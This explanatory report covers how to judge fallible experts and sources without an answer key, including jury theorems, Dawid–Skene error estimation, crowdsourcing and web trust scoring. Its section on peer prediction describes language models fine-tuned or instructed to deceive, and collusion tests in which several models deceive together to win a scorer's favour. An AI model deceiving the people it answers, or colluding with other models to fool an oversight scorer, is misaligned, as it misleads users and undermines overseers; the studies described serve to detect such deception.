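# Learning from experts who are sometimes wrong: how a learner tells reliable claims from unreliable ones without checking them

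## How a reader can judge experts without checking them

Philosophy, statistics and machine learning share the problem of learning from fallible experts. A learner has only what other people wrote about a subject, and isn't told which parts are wrong. Patients face this problem when two doctors disagree, and jurors face it when two expert witnesses do. Developers of language models face it too, because they train their models on text from the web, which contains contradictory answers to many questions.

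A reader has ten medical books that discuss whether a certain herb shortens a fever. Six authors write that it does, and four write that it does not. She has no patients or laboratory, and she is not going to study medicine. Which side should she believe, and how firmly?

A *claim* is a statement in a text or label that is either true or false. A *source* is a person or thing that makes claims, such as a doctor, an author, a website, or a worker who labels photographs. The *reliability* of a source is the share of its claims on a given subject that are true, so an author can be reliable on fevers but not on diet. An *external check* is evidence from outside the learner's material about whether a claim is true, such as a measurement or an answer key. Judging claims *in advance* means judging them before anyone has compared any of them with the world. This rules out using a trial of a remedy,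 or any record of which authors turned out to be right about other remedies.

The reader could try to settle the medical question herself or work out which authors deserve trust. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* calls the first approach extremely unpromising, because the experts' training is assumed to give them a large advantage over her. Most philosophers who write on the problem have taken the second approach.

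### Goldman's five kinds of evidence

The standard treatment is by the philosopher Alvin Goldman. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asked how a layperson can be justified in trusting one of two rival experts over the other, a question he traces back to Plato. By an expert he means someone who really has a substantial body of true beliefs in a field, more than most people have, and the skill to answer new questions with it. Reputation is not enough. His layperson has no opinions in the field that she would dare to use. A physicist can compare a colleague's claims with what she already knows about physics, but the reader of the ten books has nothing to compare them with. Goldman lists five kinds of evidence still open to her:

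- the arguments the experts give for their own view and against their rivals'
- the agreement of other experts with one side or the other
- appraisals of the experts by third parties, including degrees and other credentials
- the experts' interests and biases
- their track records

A layperson will find it hard to judge the experts' arguments directly, because most of the premises come from a field she doesn't know. But she can watch how the experts answer each other. If the four doubters explain why the patients would have recovered anyway, and none of the other six has a reply, a plausible explanation is that the doubters understand the subject better. Goldman treats this as a real but inconclusive sign. He trusts quick, smooth answers even less, because a well-coached witness can give them without knowing much.

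Credentials are an indirect form of agreement among experts. Examiners grant a degree to candidates who have mastered the methods and accept the propositions that the examiners consider basic. A school of medicine with a mistaken doctrine would therefore certify people who hold it.

An expert's interests are easier to find out about. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published reports on new cancer drugs. It found that 38% of nonprofit-sponsored studies reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. This gap alone does not show which group was closer to the truth, since companies may choose to sponsor studies of their more promising drugs. A bias that runs through a whole field is worse for the layperson, because she has no unbiased experts to compare with the biased ones.

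The last kind of evidence is track records, which Goldman thinks may be the best of all. He argues that a layperson can score an expert's past answers even if she cannot judge claims in the field, because a claim she cannot check at one time may be easy to check at another. Only an astronomer can say today whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on April 22, 2130, but anyone there on the day can look up and see. Somebody who is repeatedly right about such things, especially when there are many possible answers and a lucky guess is unlikely, must know something that others do not. The layperson can then extend her trust to people this expert trained or vouches for.

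But a track record consists of external checks made after the claims, and a reader who judges in advance has none. Her position is therefore harder than that of Goldman's layperson, who can sometimes use a track record. She has the arguments, whatever she can learn about the authors' interests, and the agreement among some authors.

### What a majority is worth

Six against four is a majority, and a classical result gives a reason to take majorities seriously. In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet proved the first jury theorem, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems*. Owen, Grofman and Feld set out his assumptions: there are two possible answers, equally likely at the start, and every voter has the same probability *p* of choosing the right one, independently of the others. This report calls such errors *independent*, meaning that once the truth is fixed,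 whether one source is wrong doesn't affect the probability that another is. As voters join, the majority's chance of being right rises towards certainty if *p* is above one half and falls towards zero if *p* is below it.

With five independent sources, the majority is right when three, four or five of them are. If each source is right 70% of the time, the probabilities of those three cases are 0.309, 0.360 and 0.168, which add up to 83.7%. If each is right 40% of the time, the total is 31.7%, so the majority is right less often than any single source. With eleven sources, the two figures move further apart, to 92.2% and 24.7%. If the sources all copy one source, the majority is right exactly as often as that source, 70% or 40%, however many copies there are.

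These are probabilities before the vote. The reader of the ten books already knows the result, and for her another formula of Condorcet's applies, which List, in *On the Significance of the Absolute Margin*, re-examines. If *h* sources take one side and *k* the other, the odds that the larger side is right are

(*p* / (1 − *p*)) raised to the power (*h* − *k*).

Only the margin of the split matters, so six to four gives the same odds as two to nothing or 501 to 499. If each source is right 70% of the time, the odds are about 5.4 to 1 for the herb, a probability of 84%. At 60% reliability the probability is 69%. At 40% it is 31%, so the reader should side with the minority. She cannot tell from the split whether the sources are right 60% or 40% of the time, because six to four is equally likely in both cases. The pattern of disagreement across many questions holds more information, and in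 1979 statisticians used it to estimate the error rates of five anaesthetists without an answer key.

Independence is the assumption that Goldman attacks. He imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes, and a rumour that reaches the hearer from four people who all heard it from the same place. To show what such agreement is worth he uses Bayes's rule, by which evidence for a claim is as strong as the ratio between two probabilities: that of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, and that of seeing it if the claim is false. A source that is right 70% of the time contributes a ratio of 0.7 to 0.3, or 2.33. When a second source makes the same claim, it multiplies this by a ratio of its own:

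P(second agrees, given that the first makes the claim and it is true) / P(second agrees, given that the first makes the claim and it is false).

A second source adds evidence for a claim only if it is more likely to agree with the first when the claim is true than when it is false. A blind follower agrees with probability 1 in both cases, so the ratio of the two probabilities is 1 and his agreement adds nothing. The same holds for someone who repeats the first source 80% of the time regardless of whether the claim is true, because 0.8/0.8 is also 1. An equally reliable source with fully independent errors would bring the total to 5.4.

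Copying can reverse the verdict on the ten books. Suppose the six favourable authors all took the claim from one old handbook, while the four doubters worked separately. There are then only five independent sources, and four of them are against the herb. If each is right 70% of the time, it is 93% likely that the herb does not work. Partial copying can also do harm. Suppose a very large number of authors each repeat a leading authority with some fixed probability and otherwise judge for themselves, with 70% accuracy. Once that probability passes about 29%, most of them will be wrong whenever the authority is wrong, so the majority view is no more reliable than the authority alone.

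The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that a reader may presume experts are independent when she knows nothing either way. Goldman disagreed, because people who work in one field are very often influenced by the same third party. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2013), in *Independent opinions?*, give a further reason for caution. They distinguish four notions of independence, and which one applies depends on what caused people's opinions, including any evidence they share. For example, ten authors who never read each other's work would still all go wrong if they had observed the same misleading epidemic.

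Coady, in *When experts disagree*, agrees with Goldman that counting experts is often a bad idea. But he denies that agreement between experts who aren't independent is worthless in general, and he says Goldman's formal argument depends on an illegitimate assumption. One possible gap in the calculation is that it treats the first source's reliability as known. When it is unknown, the fact that careful people chose to follow the source may be a reason to trust it more. This helps only if the reader can tell careful followers from careless ones, which she often can't.

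### When the reader is a language model

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text, called the context, and gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). In *pretraining*, developers first run the model on an enormous body of text and, after each batch, adjust its internal numbers so that it would have given more probability to the tokens that actually came next. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) describes this as fitting the distribution of the training text. *Fine-tuning* is later training on a smaller set, such as questions with good answers.

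Suppose a model is trained on text that includes the ten books, and the same words about the herb precede the answer in each. If the model gives probability *q* to "it works", its average penalty, known as the cross-entropy loss, is −0.6 ln *q* − 0.4 ln(1 − *q*). The loss is lowest at *q* = 0.6, where it is 0.673. A model that gave the majority answer a probability of 0.9 would have a loss of 0.984. So the best possible model under this training gives each answer the probability with which it occurred, a behaviour known as *frequency matching*. The formula doesn't depend on whether the herb works, so the optimum would stay at 0.6 even if a trial showed that the four doubters were right.

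Kalai and colleagues therefore expect models fresh from pretraining to repeat factual errors from their training text. They add that later training reduces some of these errors, such as common misconceptions and conspiracy theories, but when people write or grade the answers for that training, they in effect supply an external check. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, prove that a model with well-calibrated probabilities must also invent some facts, even if its training text contains no errors. For arbitrary facts such as birthdays, the rate of invention is close to the share of facts that occur exactly once in training.

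A preference for the truth might arise because people who are right give the same answer, while people who are wrong may each give a different one. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, points out that a model that only matches frequencies can then appear to prefer the truth. If the correct answer makes up half of the occurrences and *N* different wrong answers share the rest equally, such a model gives a probability of 0.5 to the correct answer and 0.5/*N* to each of the others. With two or more wrong answers, the correct one wins every pairwise comparison, although the model has only counted. This advantage disappears against a *coherent error*, one that follows a single consistent false rule.

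The other possibility is that the model uses the context. Frequencies depend on the preceding text, and a model that registers what kind of author wrote that text can better predict what comes next. *Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) showed this with an invented encyclopedia. One third of its authors believed a set of propositions A, another third believed a different set B, and the rest believed everything in both, contradictions included. Andreas trained a small neural network on 10,000 articles of ten propositions each, with no information about who wrote them. Of the articles the network generated, 31% were consistent with an A author, 33% with a B author, and 36% only with a mixed author. He also trained a *probe*, a simple classifier that takes a model's internal activations as input, to find out what they encode. The probe identified the type of author with 98% accuracy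 from the network's state at the fifth token of an article. When he set the network's initial state to the average for A articles, it produced A propositions 89% of the time.

The network had learned to recognize who was writing. Nothing in the encyclopedia marked A or B as true, and after an opening in the style of B, the network would continue with B. Andreas concludes that there is no reason to expect such a model, as a whole, to have a belief about any proposition. *Belief* in a model therefore has to be defined purely operationally, as what the model asserts and relies on across many differently worded questions. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) measures belief in a similar way, using direct questions, questions about a fact's causes and consequences, and rough numerical estimates.

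The context favours truth only if true claims tend to appear alongside other true claims. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, looked for this pattern in a collection of news articles in which annotators had marked the reported events as certainly true or certainly false. About 2.1% were certainly false. If these were scattered at random, two events from the same article would both be false with probability 0.00044, but the actual figure was about twice as high, at 0.0009. For a model, one falsehood in an article is therefore some evidence that there will be another.

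The researchers built a miniature world to see what a model gains by tracking this. Each training example contains two facts, which are both correct with probability ρ and otherwise both filled in at random. When there are many possible answers, a model that tracks whether the first fact was correct lowers its loss on the second by the binary entropy of ρ, which is one bit when half the examples are correct but only 0.08 bits when 99% are. Small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, first memorized the facts and later developed internal states from which a probe could separate true examples from false ones. This is probably the cleanest account of why next-token training might produce a sense of truth, but "true" in the miniature world means the answer that occurs most often in training for a given subject, so a popular error would count as true.

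A model can also follow a cue that only resembles truth. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (Wen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gave models a prompt full of labelled claims that were obviously true or obviously false, such as that the Renaissance began in Japan. It then tested them on common misconceptions and on surprising truths, such as that a day on Mercury lasts longer than a year there. The labelled examples fit two rules equally well, "say whether it is true" and "say whether it sounds true", but the rules give different answers on the test claims. Across successive saved versions of the open model OLMo3, the answers switched back and forth between the two rules. Large swings also appeared in a companion test, where the answers to the example sums ran 1, 2, 3, and a model could either do the next sum or continue the series. The 32-billion-parameter model scored 81% after 2.17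 trillion tokens of pretraining, 0% after 2.19 trillion, and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion, while accuracy on ten ordinary datasets stayed stable throughout pretraining.

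## Five anaesthetists and 45 patients: error rates from disagreement alone

Before an operation, an anaesthetist judges how fit the patient is to undergo it. Doctors often disagree about the same patient, and usually no measurement can settle who is right. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate each doctor's error rates from the doctors' answers alone. Machine-learning researchers now use the same method to combine labels from crowds of paid workers.

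In the original data, five anaesthetists graded the fitness of 45 patients on a four-point scale, working from a standard form for each patient (Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic, 2023, *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings*). The first anaesthetist went through the forms three times, several weeks apart, and the other four went through them once, giving seven grades per patient and 315 in all.

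Dawid and Skene's model does not assume that any one doctor is always right. If a hospital took its most senior doctor's answers as correct and counted every disagreement with them as an error, each of his mistakes would be recorded as an error by the colleagues who got that patient right.

### The algorithm

The model assumes that every patient has one true grade and that every doctor has a four-by-four error table. The row for true grade 2 gives the probabilities that the doctor writes 1, 2, 3 or 4 for such a patient. A table holds more information than a single accuracy figure. Suppose a cautious doctor often writes 3 for patients who are really a 2, but hardly ever makes the opposite mistake. His 3s are then much weaker evidence than his 2s, and anyone who knows his table can weigh his answers accordingly. The model also assumes that the doctors' errors are independent.

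If we knew the true grades, we could estimate the tables by counting. If we knew the tables, we could use Bayes's rule to calculate the probability of each grade for each patient. We know neither, so the algorithm starts from a guess and alternates between the two calculations. Statisticians call this kind of procedure expectation-maximization, or EM.

1. Guess the true grades. A natural start is to give each grade the share of the patient's ratings that it received, so a patient with five 2s and two 3s is a 2 with probability 5/7. Call the current probability that patient *i* has true grade *k* *w*(*i*, *k*).

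2. Estimate each doctor's error table, counting each patient towards each grade in proportion to these probabilities. If *n*(*i*, *j*, *l*) is the number of times doctor *j* gave patient *i* the grade *l*, and *n*(*i*, *j*) is the number of times he graded that patient at all, the probability that he writes *l* when the truth is *k* is

   *e*(*j*, *k*, *l*) = Σᵢ *w*(*i*, *k*) *n*(*i*, *j*, *l*) / Σᵢ *w*(*i*, *k*) *n*(*i*, *j*).

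   The share of patients with true grade *k*, written *s*(*k*), is the average of *w*(*i*, *k*) over all patients.

3. Re-estimate the grades with the new tables. If doctor *j* gave patient *i* the grade *r*(*i*, *j*), then

   *w*(*i*, *k*) = *s*(*k*) Πⱼ *e*(*j*, *k*, *r*(*i*, *j*)) / Σₘ *s*(*m*) Πⱼ *e*(*j*, *m*, *r*(*i*, *j*)).

The product has one factor for every rating, so the first anaesthetist contributes three factors. The denominator sums over all four grades so that the probabilities add up to 1.

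4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

As an example of the second step, suppose three patients currently have probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5 of being a true 2, and a doctor graded them 2, 2 and 3. The probabilities add up to 2, so the three count as two patients of true grade 2. The doctor wrote 2 for 1.5 of those two and 3 for the other 0.5, so the row for true grade 2 in his table has 75% under 2 and 25% under 3.

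A simpler case shows the effect of repetition. Three doctors each sort the same very large group of patients into fit and unfit. Half of the patients are in fact fit. The doctors are right 90%, 80% and 60% of the time, on fit and unfit patients alike. All three will agree on 44% of the patients. The third doctor will disagree with the other two on 30%, the second on 14% and the first on 12%.

Suppose the algorithm starts by taking the majority verdict as the truth. The doctors then appear to be right 88%, 86% and 70% of the time. The third doctor looks too good because his own vote counts towards the majority he is compared with. These figures give a 66% probability that the other two are right when the first doctor disagrees with both. Each later round uses the probabilities to adjust the accuracies, then uses the new accuracies to update the probabilities. The 66% falls below 50% after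 about a dozen rounds and settles at 40%. By then the algorithm has found the doctors' accuracies of 90%, 80% and 60%, and it accepts the first doctor's verdict even when both colleagues disagree with him.

Majority voting gets 87.6% of these patients right. The fitted model gets 90%, the same as the first doctor alone, because it always follows his opinion. In this example, the other two doctors' answers don't improve on his verdicts, but they show which doctor to follow.

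Dawid and Skene call EM a "slow but sure" way to obtain maximum likelihood estimates, the values that make the observed answers most probable. But Ibrahim, Kargas and colleagues (2019) point out in *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* that the likelihood can have several peaks, which makes it hard to say in general how good EM's solution is.

Small samples cause another problem. The five four-row tables contain 60 free probabilities in total, and the shares of the four grades add three more, so the anaesthetists' 315 ratings have to determine 63 numbers. Pullin and colleagues note that EM often returns probabilities of exactly 0 or 1, as it did in the 1979 paper. If the algorithm estimates that a doctor never writes 4 for a true 3, a single 4 from him rules out grade 3 for that patient, whatever the other four doctors wrote. Later iterations can't correct the estimate, because no patient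 he graded 4 will count as a 3 again. Their software avoids this by starting from a mild assumption about each doctor, roughly as if he had already graded eight patients of each true grade and got 60% of them right.

### Three sources are enough for yes/no questions

For yes/no questions, a short derivation shows how we can measure errors without knowing a single correct answer.

Let source *i* be right with probability *p*ᵢ, whether the true answer is yes or no, and let *a*ᵢ = 2*p*ᵢ − 1. Then *a*ᵢ is 1 for a source that is always right, 0 for one that guesses by coin flip and −1 for one that is always wrong. The agreement score *c*ᵢⱼ of sources *i* and *j* is the average, over all questions, of +1 when they agree and −1 when they disagree.

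Two sources agree when both are right or both are wrong. With independent errors this happens with probability *p*ᵢ*p*ⱼ + (1 − *p*ᵢ)(1 − *p*ⱼ). They disagree with probability *p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ⱼ) + (1 − *p*ᵢ)*p*ⱼ. Subtracting the second expression from the first gives

*c*ᵢⱼ = (2*p*ᵢ − 1)(2*p*ⱼ − 1) = *a*ᵢ*a*ⱼ.

One pair of sources is not enough to separate the two factors. A score of 0.48 could come from accuracies of 90% and 80%, or equally from 98% and 75%. A third source adds one unknown but two new scores, and now the equations have a solution:

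*c*₁₂*c*₁₃ / *c*₂₃ = (*a*₁*a*₂)(*a*₁*a*₃) / (*a*₂*a*₃) = *a*₁².

The three doctors with accuracies of 90%, 80% and 60% have *a* values of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.2. Their agreement scores are therefore 0.48 for the first and second, 0.16 for the first and third, and 0.12 for the second and third. Someone who sees only these scores can calculate

- *a*₁² = 0.48 × 0.16 / 0.12 = 0.64, so *a*₁ = 0.8 and the first doctor's accuracy is 90%
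- *a*₂² = 0.48 × 0.12 / 0.16 = 0.36, so *a*₂ = 0.6 and the second doctor's accuracy is 80%
- *a*₃² = 0.16 × 0.12 / 0.48 = 0.04, so *a*₃ = 0.2 and the third doctor's accuracy is 60%.

The best doctor is the one whose answers agree most with the other doctors', and can be identified without examining any patients.

In practice the scores are averages over a limited number of questions, and the formula is sensitive to errors in them. With 45 patients, the standard error of a score near 0.12 is about 0.15. The estimated score could easily be zero, in which case the formula fails, or negative, in which case the formula can give a negative value for *a*₁². Reducing the standard error to 0.01 takes about 10,000 questions. Weak sources know little, and their low scores also make it hard to establish that they are weak.

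### The mirror image

The formula gives only the square of *a*₁, so *a*₁ could be positive or negative. If the three doctors were right 10%, 20% and 40% of the time, their *a* values would be −0.8, −0.6 and −0.2, and every product of two of them would be the same as before. The answers therefore fit both descriptions equally well, even though every verdict that is correct under one is a mistake under the other.

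The reader of the ten medical books had a version of this problem when she couldn't tell from a six-to-four split whether her authors were right 60% or 40% of the time. She can work out from their answers to many questions how far each author's accuracy is from 50%, but not whether it is above or below.

She needs only a weak assumption to settle the matter. If she knows that one author is better than chance, she can tell from the signs of the scores whether each of the others is too. An author who is usually wrong will have negative scores with the good ones, and she can use him by believing the opposite of what he writes. If she doesn't know this about any of them, she has to assume that her sources are mostly better than chance. She makes that assumption implicitly if she starts an EM run from the majority verdict. Pullin and colleagues state it explicitly with their 60%.

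With more than two possible answers, the mirror image becomes a reshuffling of labels. The four true grades can be ordered in 24 ways, and the model fits the ratings equally well under any of them, as long as the rows of every doctor's table are reordered to match. This is a small worry with anaesthetists, because nobody thinks they generally write 4 when they see a 1. It would be a serious problem in a field where most authors hold the same false theory.

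### Copies and hard cases

Suppose two sources are each right 60% of the time and one copies the other, while a third works alone and is right 90% of the time. The copies agree on every question, so their score is 1. Each of them has a score of 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 with the good source. The formula then gives

- for each copy, *a*² = 1 × 0.16 / 0.16 = 1, an accuracy of 100%
- for the good source, *a*² = 0.16 × 0.16 / 1 = 0.0256, so *a* = 0.16, an accuracy of 58%.

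The formula ranks the sources in the wrong order, and partial copying is enough to cause this. If the second source copies the first on only 30% of the questions and judges the rest for itself, the formula still rates the first source at 79% and the good source at 64%.

With only three scores, you can't tell that something has gone wrong, because the formula turns them into plausible accuracies. A fourth source makes a check possible. If all errors are independent, *c*₁₂*c*₃₄, *c*₁₃*c*₂₄ and *c*₁₄*c*₂₃ must be equal, since each is the product of the same four *a* values. If we add an independent source that is right 80% of the time to the two copies and the good source, the three products are 0.48, 0.0192 and 0.0192, so the errors can't all be independent. But the first product, 0.48, contains two pairs, and the numbers don't show which pair has the dependent errors. Researchers who rated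 web pages had to look for copying by other means.

Sources can also err on the same questions without any contact, if some questions are harder than others. Suppose half of the patients are so clear that every doctor gets them right, and that on the other half each doctor is right 60% of the time, independently of the others. Each doctor's accuracy is 80%, which should give pairs a score of 0.36. The easy patients produce so much agreement that the actual score is 0.52, so the formula estimates each doctor's accuracy at 86%. Han, Adıgüzel and Carpenter (2024), in *Crowdsourcing with Difficulty*, argue that the Dawid–Skene model misses features of real rating data for reasons of this kind. They add terms for how difficult each item is, how well it separates good raters from bad ones, and how easy it is to guess. They call what their model infers "consensus categories".

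That phrase is more modest than "true grade", and it suits the anaesthetists too. All five worked from the same forms. If a form left out a patient's heart condition, all five would probably have graded that patient too favourably, and their agreement would have made them look accurate in the model's estimates.

A year later Skene and four colleagues published a larger study, *Assessment of fitness for surgical procedures and the variability of anaesthetists' judgments* (Wilson, Williams and colleagues, 1980). They gave ten anaesthetists data on 200 patients and again estimated each patient's "true" fitness by maximum likelihood. They also found clusters of anaesthetists who agreed well with each other. Agreement scores look the same whether a cluster consists of the better doctors or of doctors who learned the same habits from the same teachers.

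### When are the error tables determined at all?

For decades people used the method without a proof that it could work for more than two answers. Such a proof would have to show identifiability, meaning that unlimited data would determine the error tables, apart from the reshuffling of labels. Ibrahim and Fu (2021) summarize the history in *Crowdsourcing via Annotator Co-occurrence Imputation and Provable Symmetric Nonnegative Matrix Factorization*. Researchers first proved identifiability for special cases such as yes/no labels. Later proofs covered any number of answers, but they relied on how often each combination of answers occurs among three annotators, which takes a lot of data to estimate well.

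Ibrahim, Kargas and colleagues went back to pairs. If *A*ᵢ is source *i*'s error table, arranged so that each column belongs to one true answer, and *D* is a diagonal table with the shares of the true answers, then the table of joint frequencies for two sources is

*R*ᵢⱼ = *A*ᵢ *D* *A*ⱼᵀ,

where the T means that rows and columns change places. This is the general form of *c*ᵢⱼ = *a*ᵢ*a*ⱼ. For yes/no questions, a third source was enough to separate the factors. With more answers the pairs only suffice under an extra condition, which is roughly that for each answer there is some annotator who hardly ever gives it by mistake. For the four grades of fitness, one anaesthetist might be the person whose 4s are always real 4s, and another might have equally trustworthy 1s. Nobody needs to know in advance who these specialists are.

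Ibrahim and colleagues' main result required two separate groups of annotators, each with a specialist for every answer. Ibrahim and Fu reduced this to one set of specialists among all the annotators. Annotators don't all have to label every item, as long as enough pairs of them label some of the same items. All of these proofs assume independent errors. As of 2021, Ibrahim and Fu considered it unclear whether the data determine richer models that include item difficulty, so a researcher who drops the unrealistic assumption of independence may also lose the guarantee.

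### Thirty-one doctors inside one network

Dawid and Skene's algorithm uses only the grades as information about each patient. A neural network can also use the medical image. Guan, Gulshan and colleagues (2017), in *Who Said What*, trained such networks to grade diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can lead to blindness. The grades run from 1 (no disease) to 5 and depend on damage visible in a photograph of the back of the eye.

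Guan and colleagues used a training set of 126,522 photographs. The grades for these and for a smaller validation set came from 54 ophthalmologists and final-year trainees, most of whom graded only a small fraction of the images. Two doctors who graded the same image agreed 55.4% of the time, while doctors who graded an image again later agreed with their own earlier grade 70.7% of the time. Part of this difference may come from doctors repeating the same mistake on the same image, which would also be a reason not to count the first anaesthetist's three rounds in the 1979 data as three independent opinions. Guan and colleagues merged a doctor's repeated grades of one image into a single opinion.

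To provide an external check for the final test, three retina specialists graded 3,547 other images and discussed every disagreement until they reached a consensus. The researchers removed these specialists' grades from the training data.

The usual approach is to average the doctors' opinions on each image and train a network to predict the average. A network trained this way gave the wrong grade on 23.83% of the test images. Guan and colleagues then gave the network 31 outputs, one for each of the 30 doctors who had graded at least 1,000 images and one for all the others combined. Each output learned to predict the grade its doctor or group would give, and all of them shared the layers that process the image. For a new photograph, the network predicts all 31 opinions, including those of doctors who never saw it, and averages them. This reduced the error to 21.86%.

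In a second stage they learned how much weight to give each simulated doctor. For each training image, they took the grades from the doctors who had labelled it as the target, and tried to match them with a weighted average of the predictions from the other doctors' simulations. A simulated doctor gains weight if its predictions help to reproduce the real doctors' grades, especially if its mistakes differ from those of the other simulated doctors. This reduced the error to 20.58%, 14% lower than at the start. Letting the weights vary from image to image gave no further gain (20.63%).

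| Training method | Wrong grades on the test images |
|---|---|
| Average opinion of the doctors | 23.83% |
| Labels corrected by an EM method | 23.74% |
| Separate output for each doctor, equal weights | 21.86% |
| Separate output for each doctor, learned weights | 20.58% |

For the second row, Guan and colleagues used a later algorithm based on Dawid and Skene's, published in 2010, to estimate the doctors' reliability and correct the labels. They then trained the ordinary network on the corrected labels. The improvement was only 0.09 percentage points, a disappointing result for Dawid and Skene's approach. One likely reason is that only a few doctors graded each image, which leaves little disagreement to learn from. Guan and colleagues emphasize that combining several opinions into a single label discards the record of which doctor gave which grade, which their own network keeps. They compared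 the methods on one disease, with professionals who had broadly similar training, and they expected learned weights to help more where the doctors' abilities varied more.

### What if most of the sources are wrong?

Every method so far estimates reliability from agreement. Such a method can overrule the majority on a particular question, as it did when the first of the three doctors disagreed with the other two. But if most sources share an error across many questions, it will rate those sources as the reliable ones. Two proposals are meant to avoid this problem by using what the sources know about each other.

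Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, ask people for their own answer and for a prediction of how others will answer. They then choose the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one that is more popular than people predicted. One of their questions is whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Many people say yes because Philadelphia is large and famous. Those who know that the capital is Harrisburg also know that many others will get it wrong.

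An example with invented numbers shows why this works. Suppose 90% of people would say yes if Philadelphia were the capital, and 60% would if it were not. People know both figures but not which case is true, and at first they consider the two cases equally likely. Philadelphia is not the capital, so 60% say yes and the majority is wrong.

By Bayes's rule, someone inclined to say yes gives the first case a probability of 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.6) = 0.6. They predict that 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 60% = 78% of people will say yes. Someone inclined to say no gives the first case a probability of 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.4) = 0.2, and predicts 66%. The average prediction is 0.6 × 78% + 0.4 × 66% = 73.2%, but only 60% say yes. The rule selects "no" because it gets 40% of the votes, more than the 26.8% people predicted on average.

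The choice of numbers hardly matters. Each person's prediction is a mixture of 90% and 60%, so it lies between them. The true share is therefore below every prediction if the claim is false (60%) and above every prediction if it is true (90%). The rule does require people to have a realistic idea of how others would answer in each case, and the share saying yes has to differ between the two cases. If 60% would say yes whether or not Philadelphia was the capital, everyone would predict 60%, and neither answer would be more popular than predicted.

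A reader who has only books can't ask the writers to predict what their colleagues believe, but writers sometimes mention it anyway. A doctor might write, for example, that most of his colleagues prescribe a herb but that it does nothing. He knows the popular opinion and rejects it, while the colleagues who prescribe the herb may not know that anyone disagrees. That is some evidence that he is right, though cranks write such sentences too.

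The other proposal is peer prediction, which scores a person's answer by how well it helps to predict the answers of others. Economists designed it to reward honesty when nobody can check the answers. In January 2026 Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, applied it to language models. Several models answer the same question. A separate and usually much smaller model, here called the scorer, estimates how probable one model's answer is, first without any help and then after reading another model's answer. The model that provided the help receives

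score = log P(other answer, given this answer) − log P(other answer).

If reading the first answer raises the probability of the second from 0.2 to 0.5, the score is ln 2.5, or about 0.92. The researchers compute this score for every pair of answers and add up the results. The idea is close to the one behind the Philadelphia question. Someone who gets a tricky problem right can often guess where others will go wrong, but someone who gets it wrong can't predict the answer of a better-informed person.

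In their training experiment, Qiu and colleagues used 37,079 questions from 85 subjects and withheld the correct answers. They first fine-tuned a model with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. Four copies of an 8-billion-parameter model, one of them instructed to deceive, then supplied answers for comparison, and a scorer with just 135 million parameters rated them by peer prediction. When the first model was trained on 120,000 pairs of answers to prefer the higher-scoring one in each pair, it regained most of the lost accuracy. Replacing peer prediction with a model that judged the quality of each answer gave worse results, even though this judge had 7 billion parameters.

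Small scorers were also better at detecting deception. Models that judged answers directly did worse than random guessing against deceivers 5 to 20 times their size, while peer prediction still worked when the size difference was more than 100 times. Qiu and colleagues compare the scorer to a juror. A juror who can't solve the case alone relies much more on the witness than one who can, so the difference between an honest witness and a lying one is larger for him.

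This might still amount to majority voting, since honest models tend to resemble each other. To test that, the researchers ran one version with equal numbers of honest and deceptive models and another with models from different families, and found similar trends. In the collusion tests, which used four answering models, a 7-billion-parameter scorer gave honest answers higher scores when one model deceived, but gave deceptive answers higher scores when two or three did. A 360-million-parameter scorer still gave honest answers higher scores when two deceived, and its results were mixed when three did.

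The method's main theorem assumes that all the models share the same expectations about how answers are distributed. Under that assumption, honest answering is an equilibrium, meaning that no model gains by deviating alone, and no other equilibrium gives a higher score. Qiu and colleagues call the assumption unrealistic and prove an approximate version of the theorem for large and varied groups. Neither theorem covers models that deceive together. The method also has the mirror-image problem. If every model swapped yes and no, each answer would be exactly as informative about the others as before, and a scorer who knew of the swap would give them the same scores.

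"Honest" in the theorem means that a model reports the answer it privately arrived at, which may be mistaken. Peer prediction therefore protects much less against an error that everyone sincerely shares than against lying. Qiu and colleagues' measurements of correctness are consistent with this. The correlation between an answer's score and whether it was right was 0.19 with a 500-million-parameter scorer and −0.16 with a 7-billion-parameter scorer. Averages over whole subjects gave correlations between score and accuracy of 0.80 in mathematics and 0.82 in biology, but 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge, where a model mostly has to recall what it read.

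## Google's trust scores for 119 million web pages

The anaesthetists wrote their grades on forms, so Dawid and Skene could compare them directly. On the web, claims are scattered through text, and software has to find them before anyone can compare the sources. *Knowledge-Based Trust* (Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues, 2015) describes how a team at Google extracted such claims and scored 119 million pages by the correctness of their facts.

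Search engines traditionally judged pages by signals such as links. Google's PageRank gives a page a high score if many other pages link to it, especially pages that score highly themselves. This mostly measures popularity, so gossip sites can score highly. The new score estimates a source's reliability from the facts it contains. It doesn't penalize a page for having only a few facts, as long as they are right.

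### When the software misreads the page

The facts came from an earlier Google project, the Knowledge Vault. It used 16 programs, called extractors, to turn text into triples such as (Barack Obama, nationality, USA). By July 2014 the extractors had produced 2.8 billion triples from more than two billion pages.

Extractors make mistakes. An extractor might look for the phrase "A, the president of B" and conclude that A is a citizen of B, which is wrong when B is a company. The team had found earlier that such errors are far more common than false claims on the pages themselves. A method that attributed every false triple to the page would give many accurate pages low trust scores.

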